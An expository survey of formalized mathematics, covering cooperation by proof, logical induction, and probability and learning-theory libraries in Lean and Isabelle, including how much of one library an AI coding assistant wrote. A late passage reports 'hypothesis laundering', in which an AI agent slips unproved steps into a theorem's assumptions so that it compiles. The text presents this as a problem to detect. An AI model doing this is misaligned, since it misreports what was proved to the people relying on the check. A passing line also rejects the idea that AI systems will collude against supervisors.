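Unbounded agents can avoid the problem by using a stronger proof system. PrudentBot, from the 2014 paper, cooperates if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. The second condition lets it exploit programs that cooperate with everyone. FairBot defects against DefectBot, but PA can't prove this, because it would have to prove that FairBot's search for a proof fails, which implies that PA is consistent. PrudentBot therefore checks the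 second condition in PA+1, PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. It then cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

According to Duclaux and colleagues, a program with a budget can't do the same because it can only move to a larger budget. Their bounded PrudentBot cooperates with itself if the required proof of failure fits within k symbols, and defects against itself if it doesn't. In their experiments, they assume that such proofs don't fit, then repeat the analysis with the opposite assumption. They report that cooperation generally increases as programs learn more about each other.

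### Verdict

Lean has checked the bounded Löb theorem for f(k) = k in the system S, the cooperation of two DupocBots with large budgets, and the outcome of DupocBot against CupodBot. According to Duclaux and colleagues, Berns's library covers the unbounded modal agents. Critch's theorem for other functions f is ready to check if it assumes that S proves the growth condition. The theorem about G-fair agents also looks ready now that its proof has been repaired. The nine undecided outcomes are precisely stated open problems, so a better library alone wouldn't settle them.

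None of these theorems gives a program that can find its proof in reasonable time. The search in the 2022 paper tries strings in alphabetical order, and Python's 100 printable characters can form 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings of length 1,000. Critch and colleagues note that both programs would stop almost at once if a known proof of their cooperation came first in the search order. They conjecture that a version with a better search could run on an ordinary computer.

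No theorem shows that advanced AI systems will cooperate with each other in this way, or collude against the people who supervise them. The programs in the theorems are a few lines long, and S can prove what they do. For a large neural network, reading the weights doesn't by itself provide a short proof of how the network will act.

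## Logical induction

A program that cooperates by proof either finds its proof within the budget or doesn't. Levine points out that an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need a degree of confidence in what the program will do before any proof is available. Ordinary probability theory can't supply this. Suppose φ is the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it follows from arithmetic alone, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ. The laws of probability then make φ at least as likely as 1 + 1 = 2, so anyone who obeys them must already know the digit.

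*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces these laws with a weaker requirement. A reasoner puts a price on every sentence and revises the prices daily. The prices must not let any efficient betting strategy make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The paper proves that an algorithm can meet this requirement and derives many properties from it. No formalization seems to be public, and Levine's survey, which covers the Lean work on cooperation by proof, mentions none.

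### Sentences as shares

A deductive process is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ and so on. For example, Dₙ could contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA) that has a proof of at most n characters.

On each day n, a market gives each sentence φ a price Pₙ(φ), which is a rational number between 0 and 1. A share of φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 70 cents acts as a probability of 70%.

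A trader is a sequence of orders, one per day. The order for day n specifies how many shares of finitely many sentences to buy or sell, as a continuous function of the prices through day n. Each function combines prices and rational numbers using addition, multiplication, maximum and 1/max(1, x). A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write its order for day n in time polynomial in n.

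Requiring traders to be continuous deals with self-reference. Let χ be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought χ below 50 cents and sold it at any other price would profit at every price. A continuous trader cannot do this, because if it buys at some prices and sells at others, it must do neither at some price in between.

A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it follows the usual rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence in Dₙ true. A plausible world may still be impossible. For instance, it may make a digit of π both even and odd until the process releases a theorem connecting the two claims. A trader's net worth in a world is its cash plus the value of its shares in that world.

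A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, has a lower bound but no upper bound. Suppose a share of "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents, a trader buys one share a day, and the process releases the sentence on day 10. The trader's net worth never falls below -$4.50, and from day 10 it grows by 50 cents a day without limit.

A market is a logical inductor over a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. The main theorem is that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor.

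### Setting a price

Suppose there is only one trader and one sentence, and the trader buys 1 − 2p² shares at price p, where a negative number means selling. The trader buys half a share at 50 cents and sells 0.62 shares at 90 cents. The algorithm looks for a fixed point of the map that adds the order to the price and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The fixed point is p = 1/√2 ≈ 0.7071, where the trader neither buys nor sells. Applying the map repeatedly doesn't find it, because the map sends 0 to 1 and 1 back to 0.

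Prices must be rational numbers, so on day n the algorithm tries them one by one until it finds a price at which the order earns at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world. On day 3 the limit is 12.5 cents, and a price of 0.7 passes because the trader buys 0.02 shares and gains 0.6 cents if the sentence is true. On day 10 the limit is about 0.1 cents, so 0.7 fails but 0.707 passes.

Some traders want to buy at every price. If a trader buys 1.5 − p shares at price p, the map pushes the price up to 1, where the trader pays 50 cents for half a share. The trader can't profit, because a share is never worth more than $1.

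With several sentences, an order for one can depend on the prices of the others. The proof then uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that every continuous function from a cube to itself has a fixed point. At the fixed point, the trader buys only sentences priced at 1 and sells only sentences priced at 0, so it cannot profit in any world. The daily allowances add up to less than $1, so the trader's net worth stays below $1 forever.

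The price-setting step for arbitrary continuous orders implies Brouwer's theorem, so a cleverer proof of the step can't avoid the theorem. Let g be any continuous function from the cube to itself, and let a trader order g(v) − v at prices v. Its profit in world w is the sum of (w − v)(g(v) − v) over all sentences. Suppose the step finds prices v at which this sum is at most 0 in every world. Every point of the cube is a weighted average of worlds, so the sum is also at most 0 with g(v) in place of w. That substitution makes it a sum of squares, so it must be 0, and g(v) = v.

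### From one trader to all of them

The algorithm lists traders by going through all pairs of a program and a polynomial. For each pair, it runs the program on input n for as many steps as the polynomial allows, and uses an empty order if the program doesn't output a valid one. Every efficiently computable trader appears in this list.

A budget b then limits each trader's losses. Suppose a trader with a budget of $5 has already lost $3 in some plausible world, and today's order could lose another $8 there. The algorithm divides the order by 4, so that the order can lose only the remaining $2. A trader that never comes close to its limit trades as before.

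The next step merges all the traders into one. Trader k starts on day k, so only finitely many trade on any day. The merged trader contains a copy of trader k for every whole-dollar budget b, with its orders multiplied by 2^(−k−b). Each copy can lose at most b·2^(−k−b) dollars, which sums to $2 over all k and b.

The algorithm sets prices that keep the merged trader's net worth below $1. Trader 3 with a budget of $5 has weight 1/256. If its net worth were X dollars in some plausible world, the merged trader would have at least X/256 − 2 dollars, so X must be below 768. In general, the net worth of trader k with a budget of b dollars stays below 3·2^(k+b) dollars. No trader can exploit the market, because one that did would have bounded losses, so a copy of it with a large enough budget would trade exactly as it does and eventually pass that limit.

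### Four properties and their missing rates

Assume the market is a logical inductor over a consistent theory such as PA, which means that the deductive process eventually rules out exactly the worlds that contradict the theory.

- Convergence: for every sentence φ, the price Pₙ(φ) has a limit.
- Provability induction: if an efficient program generates theorems φ₁, φ₂, …, then Pₙ(φₙ) → 1. If it generates disprovable sentences, then Pₙ(φₙ) → 0.
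- Calibration: let an efficient program generate sentences φ₁, φ₂, …, each provable or disprovable. Give φᵢ weight 0 if its price on day i is outside the range from a to b, and weight 1 if it is inside by more than a margin δᵢ, with a linear transition between. If the weights have an infinite sum, the weighted proportion of theorems among the first n sentences has a limit point between a and b. If the proportion converges, its limit is in that range.
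- Self-trust: let qₙ be the price of φₙ on a later day f(n), and let pₙ be a probability. Let wₙ be 0 if qₙ ≤ pₙ and 1 if qₙ > pₙ + δₙ, with a linear transition between. Then lim inf (Eₙ[1(φₙ)·wₙ] − pₙ·Eₙ[wₙ]) ≥ 0.

In the last property, 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise, and Eₙ is the market's estimate of an unknown quantity, computed from the prices on day n. An efficient program must generate the sentences φₙ and the margins δₙ > 0, and the probabilities pₙ may also depend continuously on past prices. Day f(n) must come after day n and be computable in time polynomial in f(n).

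Roughly, self-trust means that today's price for φ, conditional on its later price being above 95 cents, is at least 95 cents. This is a probabilistic form of the trust that Löb's theorem denies to provers. The weight wₙ has to be gradual because a sharp cutoff would make the self-trust statement false. For example, if φₙ is the sentence "the price of this sentence on day f(n) will be below 50 cents", then φₙ is false whenever that price is 50 cents or more.

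The convergence proof uses a trader that buys φ when its price is low and sells when its price is high, never holding more than one share. If the price kept swinging between two levels, this trader would earn a fixed amount per swing. Provability induction applies, for example, to a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but for which no single proof covers every input. For large n, the market on day n assigns a probability near 1 to the claim that the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2, although the program might not finish running until long afterwards.

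The calibration theorem guarantees only that the proportion of true sentences keeps returning to the right range, not that it stays there. Suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and each block is all true or all false, depending on an unpredictable digit of π. A price of 50 cents is reasonable for each block, but most of the sentences so far are true after a true block and false after a false one.

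All four properties concern limits, and none includes a rate of convergence. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function can give, for every theorem φ and every ε > 0, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε. Such a function would make it possible to decide whether any sentence is a theorem, by searching for a proof while also searching for an ε and a later day on which the price is at or below 1 − ε. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence has a limit below 1.

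The limit of 3·2^(k+b) dollars doesn't give a rate either. Suppose trader 20, with a budget of $2, buys a theorem whenever its price is below 90 cents, waits for the deductive process to release it, and then buys the next. Each completed purchase earns at least 10 cents, so the trader can complete at most about 126 million purchases. But it has to wait for a proof before buying again, and the proof may take arbitrarily long.

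### Setting running time aside

The existence proof uses very little about traders or logic. It needs a list of traders and, for each day, a set of plausible worlds that never grows. It doesn't use the fact that plausible worlds respect "and" and "or", except to show that a program can identify them. In Lean, the core of the theorem could read:

```
theorem exists_unexploited {S : Type*}
    (plausible : ℕ → Set (S → Bool)) (shrinks : Antitone plausible)
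    (T : ℕ → Trader S) :
    ∃ P : ℕ → S → ℝ, (∀ n s, P n s ∈ Set.Icc (0 : ℝ) 1) ∧
      ∀ k, ¬ Exploits plausible (T k) P := by
  sorry
```

`Trader` and `Exploits` stand for the definitions above, with real prices in place of rational ones. The algorithm no longer has to search for a rational price, so the merged trader never makes any profit. A formalization should include one market that a listed trader exploits, such as the one that always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, to show that `Exploits` can be satisfied.

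An edge case arises if the deductive process contradicts itself. No world is plausible from some day on, so the budgeting step takes the smallest of an empty set of scaling factors. Lean defines the infimum of an empty set of reals as 0, which cancels the order. The theorem still holds because only finitely many days then count towards any trader's net worth.

This version keeps the original's convergence result if the list includes, for each sentence and each pair of rational price levels, a trader that buys below the lower level and sells above the higher one. Provability induction also holds for any countable family of theorem sequences if the list includes the matching traders. Each trader can look up which sentences the deductive process has settled, whereas the original proof needs a fast approximate check.

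But the version with a list omits the claim that the market is computable. Recovering that claim requires one program that can produce every order of every listed trader. If the theory can describe computations, no list with such a program can contain all computable traders. Against any computable market, a trader with unlimited time could calculate today's price of χ in advance, buy if it is below 50 cents and sell otherwise. It would gain at least 50 cents each time, and by waiting for each sentence to be settled before trading the next, it would exploit the market.

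Polynomial time is a convenient limit on traders, but not a necessary one. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a stricter limit gives a weaker market that runs faster, and a looser limit gives a stronger market that runs slower. Primitive recursive traders look easier to formalize, because Mathlib already has a theory of primitive recursive functions. In a primitive recursive program, the length of every loop is fixed before the loop starts. These programs include all polynomial-time programs, so a market that no primitive recursive trader can exploit also satisfies the original criterion. It would be even slower than the original market, which is already too slow to run in practice.

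### What the libraries hold

| Ingredient | Where the proof needs it | State of the libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences and truth assignments | Plausible worlds | Foundation, the Lean logic library, covers propositional and first-order logic |
| Exact rational arithmetic | Evaluating orders and searching for prices | Standard in Lean and Isabelle |
| Brouwer's theorem | Pricing several sentences at once | In Isabelle's analysis library; apparently not in Mathlib |
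| Polynomial-time programs | The criterion as published | Mathlib has a definition, but apparently little theory |
| Computations described in arithmetic | Self-trust | Probably largely in Foundation |

Mathlib lacks the required version of Brouwer's theorem, but adding it shouldn't take long, given what automated provers can already do in Lean. Proving that particular programs run in polynomial time would take more work.

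For self-trust, the theory must prove facts about the program that sets the prices. Reservoir lists definability in arithmetic and the undecidability of first-order logic among Foundation's contents, and the usual proofs of undecidability rely on describing computations. Self-trust requires no bounds on proof length, so it should avoid the part of the Lean work on bounded cooperation that took the most effort. Still, someone would have to write the whole pricing algorithm in a form that Foundation can represent.

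The published proof of provability induction would also fail if a Lean definition represented traders' orders as ordinary expression trees. In the proof, each day's order depends on all earlier orders that are still unsettled. Written as a tree, the order for day n could contain about 2ⁿ copies of the first one, so the trader would not be efficient. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their order functions as a generalization of arithmetic circuits, in which one intermediate result can feed into several others without being copied.

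One proof can cover both provability induction and the theorem on pseudorandom sequences. The paper shows that if a sequence of sentences is pseudorandom relative to the market, with true sentences appearing at frequency p, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to p. For instance, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" should approach 10 cents if no efficient method predicts the digits. Provability induction is the case p = 1, because any selection from a sequence of theorems contains only true sentences.

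No correction to the main theorem seems to have appeared, though the proofs contain small errors. In the proof that limiting prices obey the laws of probability, one line gives the value of a share of "not both φ and ψ", but the trader holds a share of "φ or ψ". The next line has the right sentence. Lean would reject the incorrect line, but the error doesn't affect the theorem.

### Good reasoning under limits

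*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) presents the criterion as implying desirable properties of bounded reasoners. The 2016 paper claims only that the criterion captures a portion of good reasoning. Its best evidence is that the algorithm satisfies 12 of the 17 requirements the paper collects from earlier work, although it was designed to meet only two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation.

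The criterion does not measure accuracy, however, because a market that prices every sentence at its true value from the first day can fail it. Let a₁, a₂, … be unrelated claims that are all false, and let the deductive process release "not aₙ" on day 2n. The market prices each aₙ at zero, so a trader that buys one share of aₙ on each day n can never lose money. On day n, the process has not yet refuted about half of the claims the trader holds, and some plausible world makes all of those claims true. The trader's net worth in such worlds grows without bound as n increases, so the trader exploits the market.

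The same trader shows that a logical inductor must learn this sequence slowly. If the prices Pₙ(aₙ) had a finite sum, the trader would spend a bounded amount in total and exploit the market. Provability induction implies that the prices tend to 0, but their sum must be infinite, so the inductor's errors on this sequence can't shrink like 1/n².

The criterion applies to a market and a deductive process together, and the perfect market fails it. A defender could reply that the perfect market was built for one process, while the algorithm in the paper works for every process, and that a reasoner who sees only the released sentences can't be sure the pattern will continue. That is a fair defence of the algorithm, but not of the criterion.

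The criterion also doesn't constrain the prices on any particular day. *Logical Induction* proves that changing the prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether a market is a logical inductor. A market with absurd prices for the first trillion days can therefore qualify, which makes the criterion hard to apply to an agent that has to act soon.

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge most of the practical limits. Their algorithm uses resources inefficiently, can't prioritize questions, and isn't meant for practical use. They compare it to Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction, which is uncomputable but resembles practical methods that combine many predictors. They suggest testing a version with a limited domain, fast traders and approximate prices to see whether it learns to follow logical patterns.

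### Verdict

The existence theorem for a given list of traders can be formalized in Isabelle now, and in Lean once someone adds Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The published version, with polynomial-time traders and a computable market, first needs additions to the library, mainly a usable theory of running time. A version with primitive recursive traders may be easier to formalize.

A proof assistant could now check the convergence, provability induction and calibration results in the version with a list. It can't check self-trust until its library supports representing the pricing algorithm in arithmetic. The claim that logical induction describes good bounded reasoning is not a theorem, so a proof assistant can't check it.

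## Probability and learning theory in proof libraries

The logical induction theorems guarantee accurate prices in the limit but give no rates of convergence. Statistical learning theory makes the stronger assumption that examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, which allows it to give explicit error bounds for a given number of examples. Its proofs need a good deal of probability theory, most of which the libraries now have.

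### Probability theory in Lean and Isabelle

Isabelle had an early lead in formalized probability. *A formally verified proof of the Central Limit Theorem* (Avigad, Hölzl and Serafin, 2014) describes an Isabelle proof that the suitably scaled sum of many independent quantities with the same distribution and finite variance is approximately normal. The proof uses the characteristic function of a quantity X, φ(t) = E[e^(itX)]. The characteristic function of a sum of independent quantities is the product of their characteristic functions, and it is fairly easy to show that this product approaches the normal distribution's function, e^(−t²/2). The harder part is Lévy's continuity theorem: if characteristic functions converge at every t, the distributions converge too.

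Mathlib gained basic measure theory around 2019, according to *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025). By 2025 Lean projects had formalized Brownian motion, a random continuous path whose changes over separate time intervals are independent and normal. *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean* (Degenne, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2025) first uses Kolmogorov's extension theorem to combine the distributions at finitely many times into one distribution over all times. Continuity involves uncountably many times at once, so it requires a further step. The Kolmogorov–Chentsov theorem supplies a version with continuous paths that agrees with the original at each time with probability 1. *A Machine-Checked Itô Calculus for Brownian Motion* (2026) builds on this work.

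The table gives the year of the paper or library file that introduced each topic, so some dates are approximate. A Markov kernel is a probability distribution that depends on the current state, like the transition probabilities of a decision process. A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its current value, like a gambler's wealth in a fair game.

| Topic | Lean | Isabelle |
|---|---|---|
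| Measures and integrals | About 2019 | About 2011 |
| Conditional expectation | 2021 | About 2016 |
| Markov kernels | 2022 | By 2017 |
| Martingale convergence | 2022 | 2023 |
| Strong law of large numbers | 2022 | 2021 |
| Central limit theorem | By early 2026, in a separate project | 2014 |
| Brownian motion | 2025, in a separate project | Apparently missing |

Rocq has a library for discrete probability and information theory. Since 2025, Rocq has also had proofs of Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities, which bound the chance that an average is far from its expected value.

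### From training error to test error

Suppose 1,000 people answer 20 yes-or-no questions by flipping coins. About 21 will get 15 or more right. Their scores don't predict how they would do on new questions, because the same questions were used to both select and grade them. A learning algorithm has the same problem when it searches a large class of models for one that fits the training examples well.

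A generalization bound limits the gap between training error and test error. Since the algorithm picks a model after seeing the data, the bound has to hold for every model in the class at once. Sonoda and colleagues therefore work with the uniform deviation of a class of functions f on a sample x₁, …, xₙ:

UD = sup_f |(1/n) Σ f(xₖ) − E[f(x)]|.

If f(x) is a model's loss on example x, the first term is the model's training error and the second is its test error. The supremum is the largest gap between the two across all the models.

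The size of this gap depends on how flexible the class is. Rademacher complexity measures flexibility by how well the class can fit random noise. For a given sample, it is the average, over all 2ⁿ ways of choosing signs σₖ = ±1, of

sup_f |(1/n) Σ σₖ f(xₖ)|.

If the functions take the values ±1 and can match every pattern of signs, the complexity is 1. If the class contains only the constant function 1, the complexity for n = 100 is about 0.08, the typical imbalance between heads and tails in 100 tosses. Let Rₙ be the average complexity over samples of size n. If every function satisfies |f(x)| ≤ b, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

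UD ≤ 2Rₙ + b·√(2 ln(1/δ)/n).

### The Lean proof of the bound

The first step, symmetrization, shows that the average of UD is at most 2Rₙ. It uses a second "ghost" sample x′₁, …, x′ₙ from the same distribution. Replacing E[f(x)] with the average of f over the ghost sample can only increase the expected supremum. Since xₖ and x′ₖ have the same distribution, exchanging them reverses the sign of f(xₖ) − f(x′ₖ) but leaves the expected supremum unchanged. Each difference can therefore be multiplied by a random sign σₖ. Separating the f(xₖ) terms from the f(x′ₖ) terms then gives an upper bound with two parts, each with average Rₙ.

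The second step shows that UD is rarely much larger than its average. Changing one example changes UD by at most 2b/n. By McDiarmid's inequality, if changing the kth of n independent inputs changes a quantity by at most cₖ, the quantity exceeds its mean by ε or more with probability at most exp(−2ε²/Σcₖ²). With cₖ = 2b/n, this bound is exp(−ε²n/(2b²)). Setting it equal to δ and solving for ε gives the last term of the bound on UD.

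Textbooks usually prove McDiarmid's inequality with conditional expectations. Sonoda and colleagues wrote out the integrals instead, because the abstract definition of conditional expectation makes concrete calculations awkward. They also had to prove that the coordinates of a product space satisfy the required independence condition, a fact they couldn't find in Mathlib. Much of the remaining code proves that functions are integrable.

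UD may also not have a probability distribution. The supremum of measurable functions is guaranteed to be measurable when there are countably many of them, but most model classes are uncountable. Sonoda and colleagues first prove the bound for countable classes, then extend it to classes whose parameters form a separable space, meaning one with a countable subset that comes arbitrarily close to every point. If f(x) and its expectation E[f(x)] both vary continuously with the parameters, the supremum over that subset equals the full supremum. They derive the continuity of E[f(x)] from the bound b and a mild condition on the parameter space. They couldn't find this set of conditions stated together in a textbook.

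The bound is useful only if someone can estimate Rₙ. Dudley's entropy integral does this for general classes. Let N(u) be the smallest number of functions in the class such that every other one is within u of them, measured by root-mean-square distance on the sample. If no function has root-mean-square size above c, the complexity is at most

4ε + (12/√n) ∫ √(ln N(u)) du, with u from ε to c/2,

for every ε between 0 and c/2. The proof approximates each function by a chain of increasingly close neighbours, halving the distance at each link, and bounds the contribution of each link separately. The argument controls the signed sum rather than its absolute value, so the Lean theorem uses a version of Rademacher complexity without the absolute value. Textbooks often hide this difference, whereas the library has separate lemmas for converting between the two.

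### One checked bound with numbers

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the internal activations of a language model, for example to detect false statements. Suppose its input is a vector x of 4,096 activations, scaled to have length at most 1, and each input has a label y = ±1. The probe predicts the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, where the weight vector w also has length at most 1. The margin y⟨w, x⟩ is positive when the prediction is right. It equals ⟨w, yx⟩, so the margins form a class of linear functions of yx. Sonoda and colleagues prove that the Rademacher complexity of such a class is at most XW/√n, where X and W are the maximum lengths of the inputs and weight vectors and n is the number of samples.

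With 10,000 examples the complexity is at most 0.01. Margins lie between −1 and 1, so b = 1, and for δ = 0.01 the bound is

2 × 0.01 + √(2 ln 100/10,000) ≈ 0.020 + 0.030 = 0.050.

With 99% probability, the average margin on new data is therefore within about 0.05 of the average on the training data, for every w at once. This bound doesn't depend on the number of activations. The Lean theorem requires |f(x)| ≤ b at every point of the data space, so applying it means taking the unit ball itself as that space.

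This also bounds the error rate. Every margin is at most 1, and an error has a margin of at most 0, so the error rate is at most 1 minus the average margin. If the average training margin is 0.8, the error rate on new data is at most about 25%. If it is 0.1, which is more likely in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is a useless 95%, even if the probe is very accurate.

Allowing longer weight vectors increases the margins, but the short argument fails if margins can exceed 1. The usual remedy combines a loss that stays constant for margins above 1 with a contraction inequality, which limits how much such a loss can add to the complexity. Sonoda and colleagues leave contraction inequalities to future work.

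Dudley's integral also applies to linear functions, but gives a much weaker bound. With 10 activations instead of 4,096, the standard estimate N(u) ≤ (1 + 2/u)¹⁰ gives a complexity bound of about 0.30, thirty times the direct one. Dudley's integral is useful because it applies to classes for which no direct calculation is available.

### The empirical-process library of 2026

In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) describe a much larger Lean library, with about 30,000 lines and more than 1,000 theorems and lemmas. They present it as built from scratch, but Sonoda and colleagues note that it started with a small amount of code from their own project and from a project on the central limit theorem.

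Its largest addition is Gaussian Lipschitz concentration. McDiarmid's inequality requires that no single input can change the result by more than a fixed amount, which rules out most functions of normally distributed noise. The new theorem instead assumes that f is L-Lipschitz, meaning that moving the input by a distance s changes f by at most Ls. If X is a vector of independent standard normal quantities, then

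P(|f(X) − E[f(X)]| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−t²/(2L²)).

The bound does not depend on the number of coordinates. For example, a vector with 10,000 such coordinates has an average length of about 100. Length is a 1-Lipschitz function, so the vector's length differs from its average by 3 or more with probability at most 2.3%.

The proof starts from an inequality for random signs and uses the central limit theorem to extend it to one normal variable. A separate argument generalizes it to many variables, and a differential inequality then gives the exponential bound. Zhang and colleagues believe that no proof assistant previously had all of these Gaussian tools.

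The library also has localized bounds, which consider only functions within some distance δ of the true one. The uniform deviation covers every function in the class, including poor ones that no sensible algorithm would return. For least-squares regression with noise of standard deviation σ, let G(δ) measure how well the functions within δ can fit pure noise. The critical radius δ* is the smallest δ > 0 for which G(δ)/δ ≤ δ/(2σ). For any t ≥ δ*, the average squared prediction error is at least 16tδ* with probability at most exp(−ntδ*/(2σ²)). In linear regression with r independent features, this gives an error bound proportional to σ²r/n. Quadrupling the data cuts this bound to a quarter, but only halves a bound proportional to 1/√n.

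### How much of it AI wrote

Zhang and colleagues supervised Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model, for about 500 hours. They estimate that it proved about 15% of the declarations on its own, filled in details from a sketch for about 30%, worked from a full proof in words for about 40%, and needed a person to intervene in the remaining 15%. So people supplied most of the proof ideas, although Claude Code wrote most of the Lean code. Its first attempts failed about 70% of the time with loose instructions and about 15% of the time with a detailed plan.

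Many failures came from steps that textbooks compress. One proof extended an inequality from smooth functions to a larger class by "a Fatou-type argument". Fatou's lemma, a result about limits of integrals, applies to nonnegative functions, but the function here, t ln t, is negative between 0 and 1. The AI system failed with three versions of the instructions and succeeded with the fourth, which told it to shift the function first. The proof of Dudley's theorem needed a similar shift. The textbook also left a gap in extending the inequality to the larger class, which Zhang and colleagues had to fill with new lemmas about smooth approximation.

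They also found that three of the lemmas they had asked the system to prove were false. One replaced an integral with the area of a rectangle, which is an upper bound only if the function is monotone, and this function wasn't. The system kept leaving a `sorry` and proposing bigger rewrites until a person found a counterexample.

### Extra assumptions and misplaced constants

Zhang and colleagues conclude that textbooks omit assumptions their theorems need, mainly about integrability. This criticism seems unfair for the localized error bound. The Lean version assumes that the supremum of a noise term is finite and, at two radii, integrable. Both assumptions follow from the definitions, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the supremum by a constant times the length of the noise vector, which has a finite average.

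The Lean version also assumes that some function in the class lies at distance exactly √(tδ*) from the true one. The class is star-shaped, meaning that it contains every function on the line segment between the true function and any other member. So if no function lies at exactly that distance, none lies further away, and the bound is trivially true. None of these assumptions is needed, and removing them would make the Lean theorem stronger.

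*Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem "hypothesis laundering". An AI agent that can't prove a step may add it to the theorem as an assumption, and the result still compiles without a `sorry`. Hiding the assumption in a definition is "definition drift". In the paper's system, a separate agent must trace every assumption to a passage in the textbook or a requirement of Lean, and reject any it can't trace. Wei and colleagues used the system to formalize results on how estimators behave as sample size grows. The assumptions in the localized bound are a mild case, since Zhang and colleagues list and explain them.

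The linear regression theorem has a more serious problem. In the informal version, the error is at most C₁σ²r/n with probability at least 1 − exp(−C₂r), where the constants C₁ and C₂ are supposed to be the same for all problems. But the printed Lean statement introduces them after the sample size, the data and the estimator, so they may depend on all three. This makes the statement almost empty, because for any fixed problem and any estimator, one can set C₂ = 1 and choose C₁ large enough for the bound to hold with the required probability. The proof probably produces universal constants, in which case moving "there exist C₁ and C₂" to the front of the statement would repair the theorem.

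### PAC learning and its measurability condition

A class of classifiers is PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some number of examples is enough to learn it, whatever distribution they come from. In 2019 Bagnall and Stewart used Coq to prove a bound on how far test error exceeds training error for any finite class, and applied it to small neural networks. Every network stored on a computer belongs to a finite class, but the bound is of limited use because it requires so much data. For a network with a million 16-bit parameters, guaranteeing a gap of at most 5 percentage points takes about 2.2 billion examples. *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps* (Tassarotti, Vajjha and colleagues, 2019) uses Lean 3 to prove that classifiers comparing one number with a threshold are PAC learnable. The proof includes showing that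 the learning algorithm is measurable, which textbooks tend to assume. In 2025 Hirata added the no-free-lunch theorem to Isabelle's archive.

The general theory uses the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2, because no interval contains the outer two of three points but not the middle one. By the fundamental theorem of statistical learning, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, provided certain sets are measurable.

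A consistent learner always chooses a hypothesis that fits all its training examples. The usual proof shows that finite VC dimension makes every such learner PAC, but a formal version of the theorem would be false without the measurability condition. *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* (2026) constructs a class of Borel sets with VC dimension 1 and a consistent learner for it that isn't PAC.

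Gupta (2026), in *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning*, uses Lean to determine how much measurability the proof needs. Symmetrization involves the event that some hypothesis does much worse on the ghost sample than on the training sample. Earlier work required a condition that makes this event a Borel set, one of the standard measurable sets. Gupta proves it is enough for the event to differ from a Borel set by a set of probability 0. This weaker condition holds whenever the hypotheses have parameters in a standard space and the prediction is a measurable function of parameters and input together, as in ordinary neural networks. The class in the counterexample can't be described this way.

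Gupta's *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* contains the fundamental theorem. It has 354 theorems in about 21,500 lines, and a person produced it by guiding an AI-driven proof search.

Some new results in learning theory come with Lean proofs and a list of what those proofs leave out. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) has about 4,500 lines of Lean. Lean fully checks the lower bound using distributions with finitely many outcomes, much as in Irving's debate proof, but the last calculation for the upper bound is on paper only. For one result in *An Accuracy-Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (2026), Lean has checked that a suitable learner exists, while the paper's proof constructs a particular training algorithm.

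### PAC-Bayes, online learning and Solomonoff induction

PAC-Bayes bounds replace the size of the class with the distance between two probability distributions over models: a prior P chosen before seeing the data and a distribution Q chosen afterwards. In a common form, for losses between 0 and 1, the average test error under Q exceeds the average training error by at most

√((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n))

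for every Q at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. With 60,000 examples, a divergence of 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the gap is at most about 0.09. *FormalSLT*, a Lean library, lists PAC-Bayes bounds among its results, along with confidence sequences, which remain valid however often someone checks the data.

In online learning, examples arrive one at a time, possibly from an adversary, and the learner predicts each label before seeing it. The Littlestone dimension is the smallest mistake bound that a learner can guarantee if some hypothesis in the class fits all the labels. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, give exact, Lean-checked formulas for the dimension of intervals and related classes. For an unknown interval among seven points, the best learner makes at most 4 mistakes. An adversary can force 5 mistakes from the obvious strategy, which is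 to answer "no" until the first positive example and then search for each endpoint by halving.

Regret bounds compare the learner with the best hypothesis in hindsight, without assuming that any hypothesis is always right. The standard bound for finitely many hypotheses needs only finite sums and logarithms, so it is at least ready to check. Gupta's library already uses the multiplicative weights method, whose usual analysis is a regret bound.

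Proof libraries cover much less of algorithmic information theory, which studies the lengths of programs. *Every Computably Enumerable Random Real Is Provably Computably Enumerable Random* (2008) includes an Isabelle proof of the Kraft–Chaitin theorem. The theorem concerns requests for binary codewords of lengths n₁, n₂ and so on. If the sum of 2^(−nᵢ) is at most 1, a program can answer each request as it arrives without making one codeword the beginning of another. For lengths 2, 1 and 2, it could answer 00, 1 and 01.

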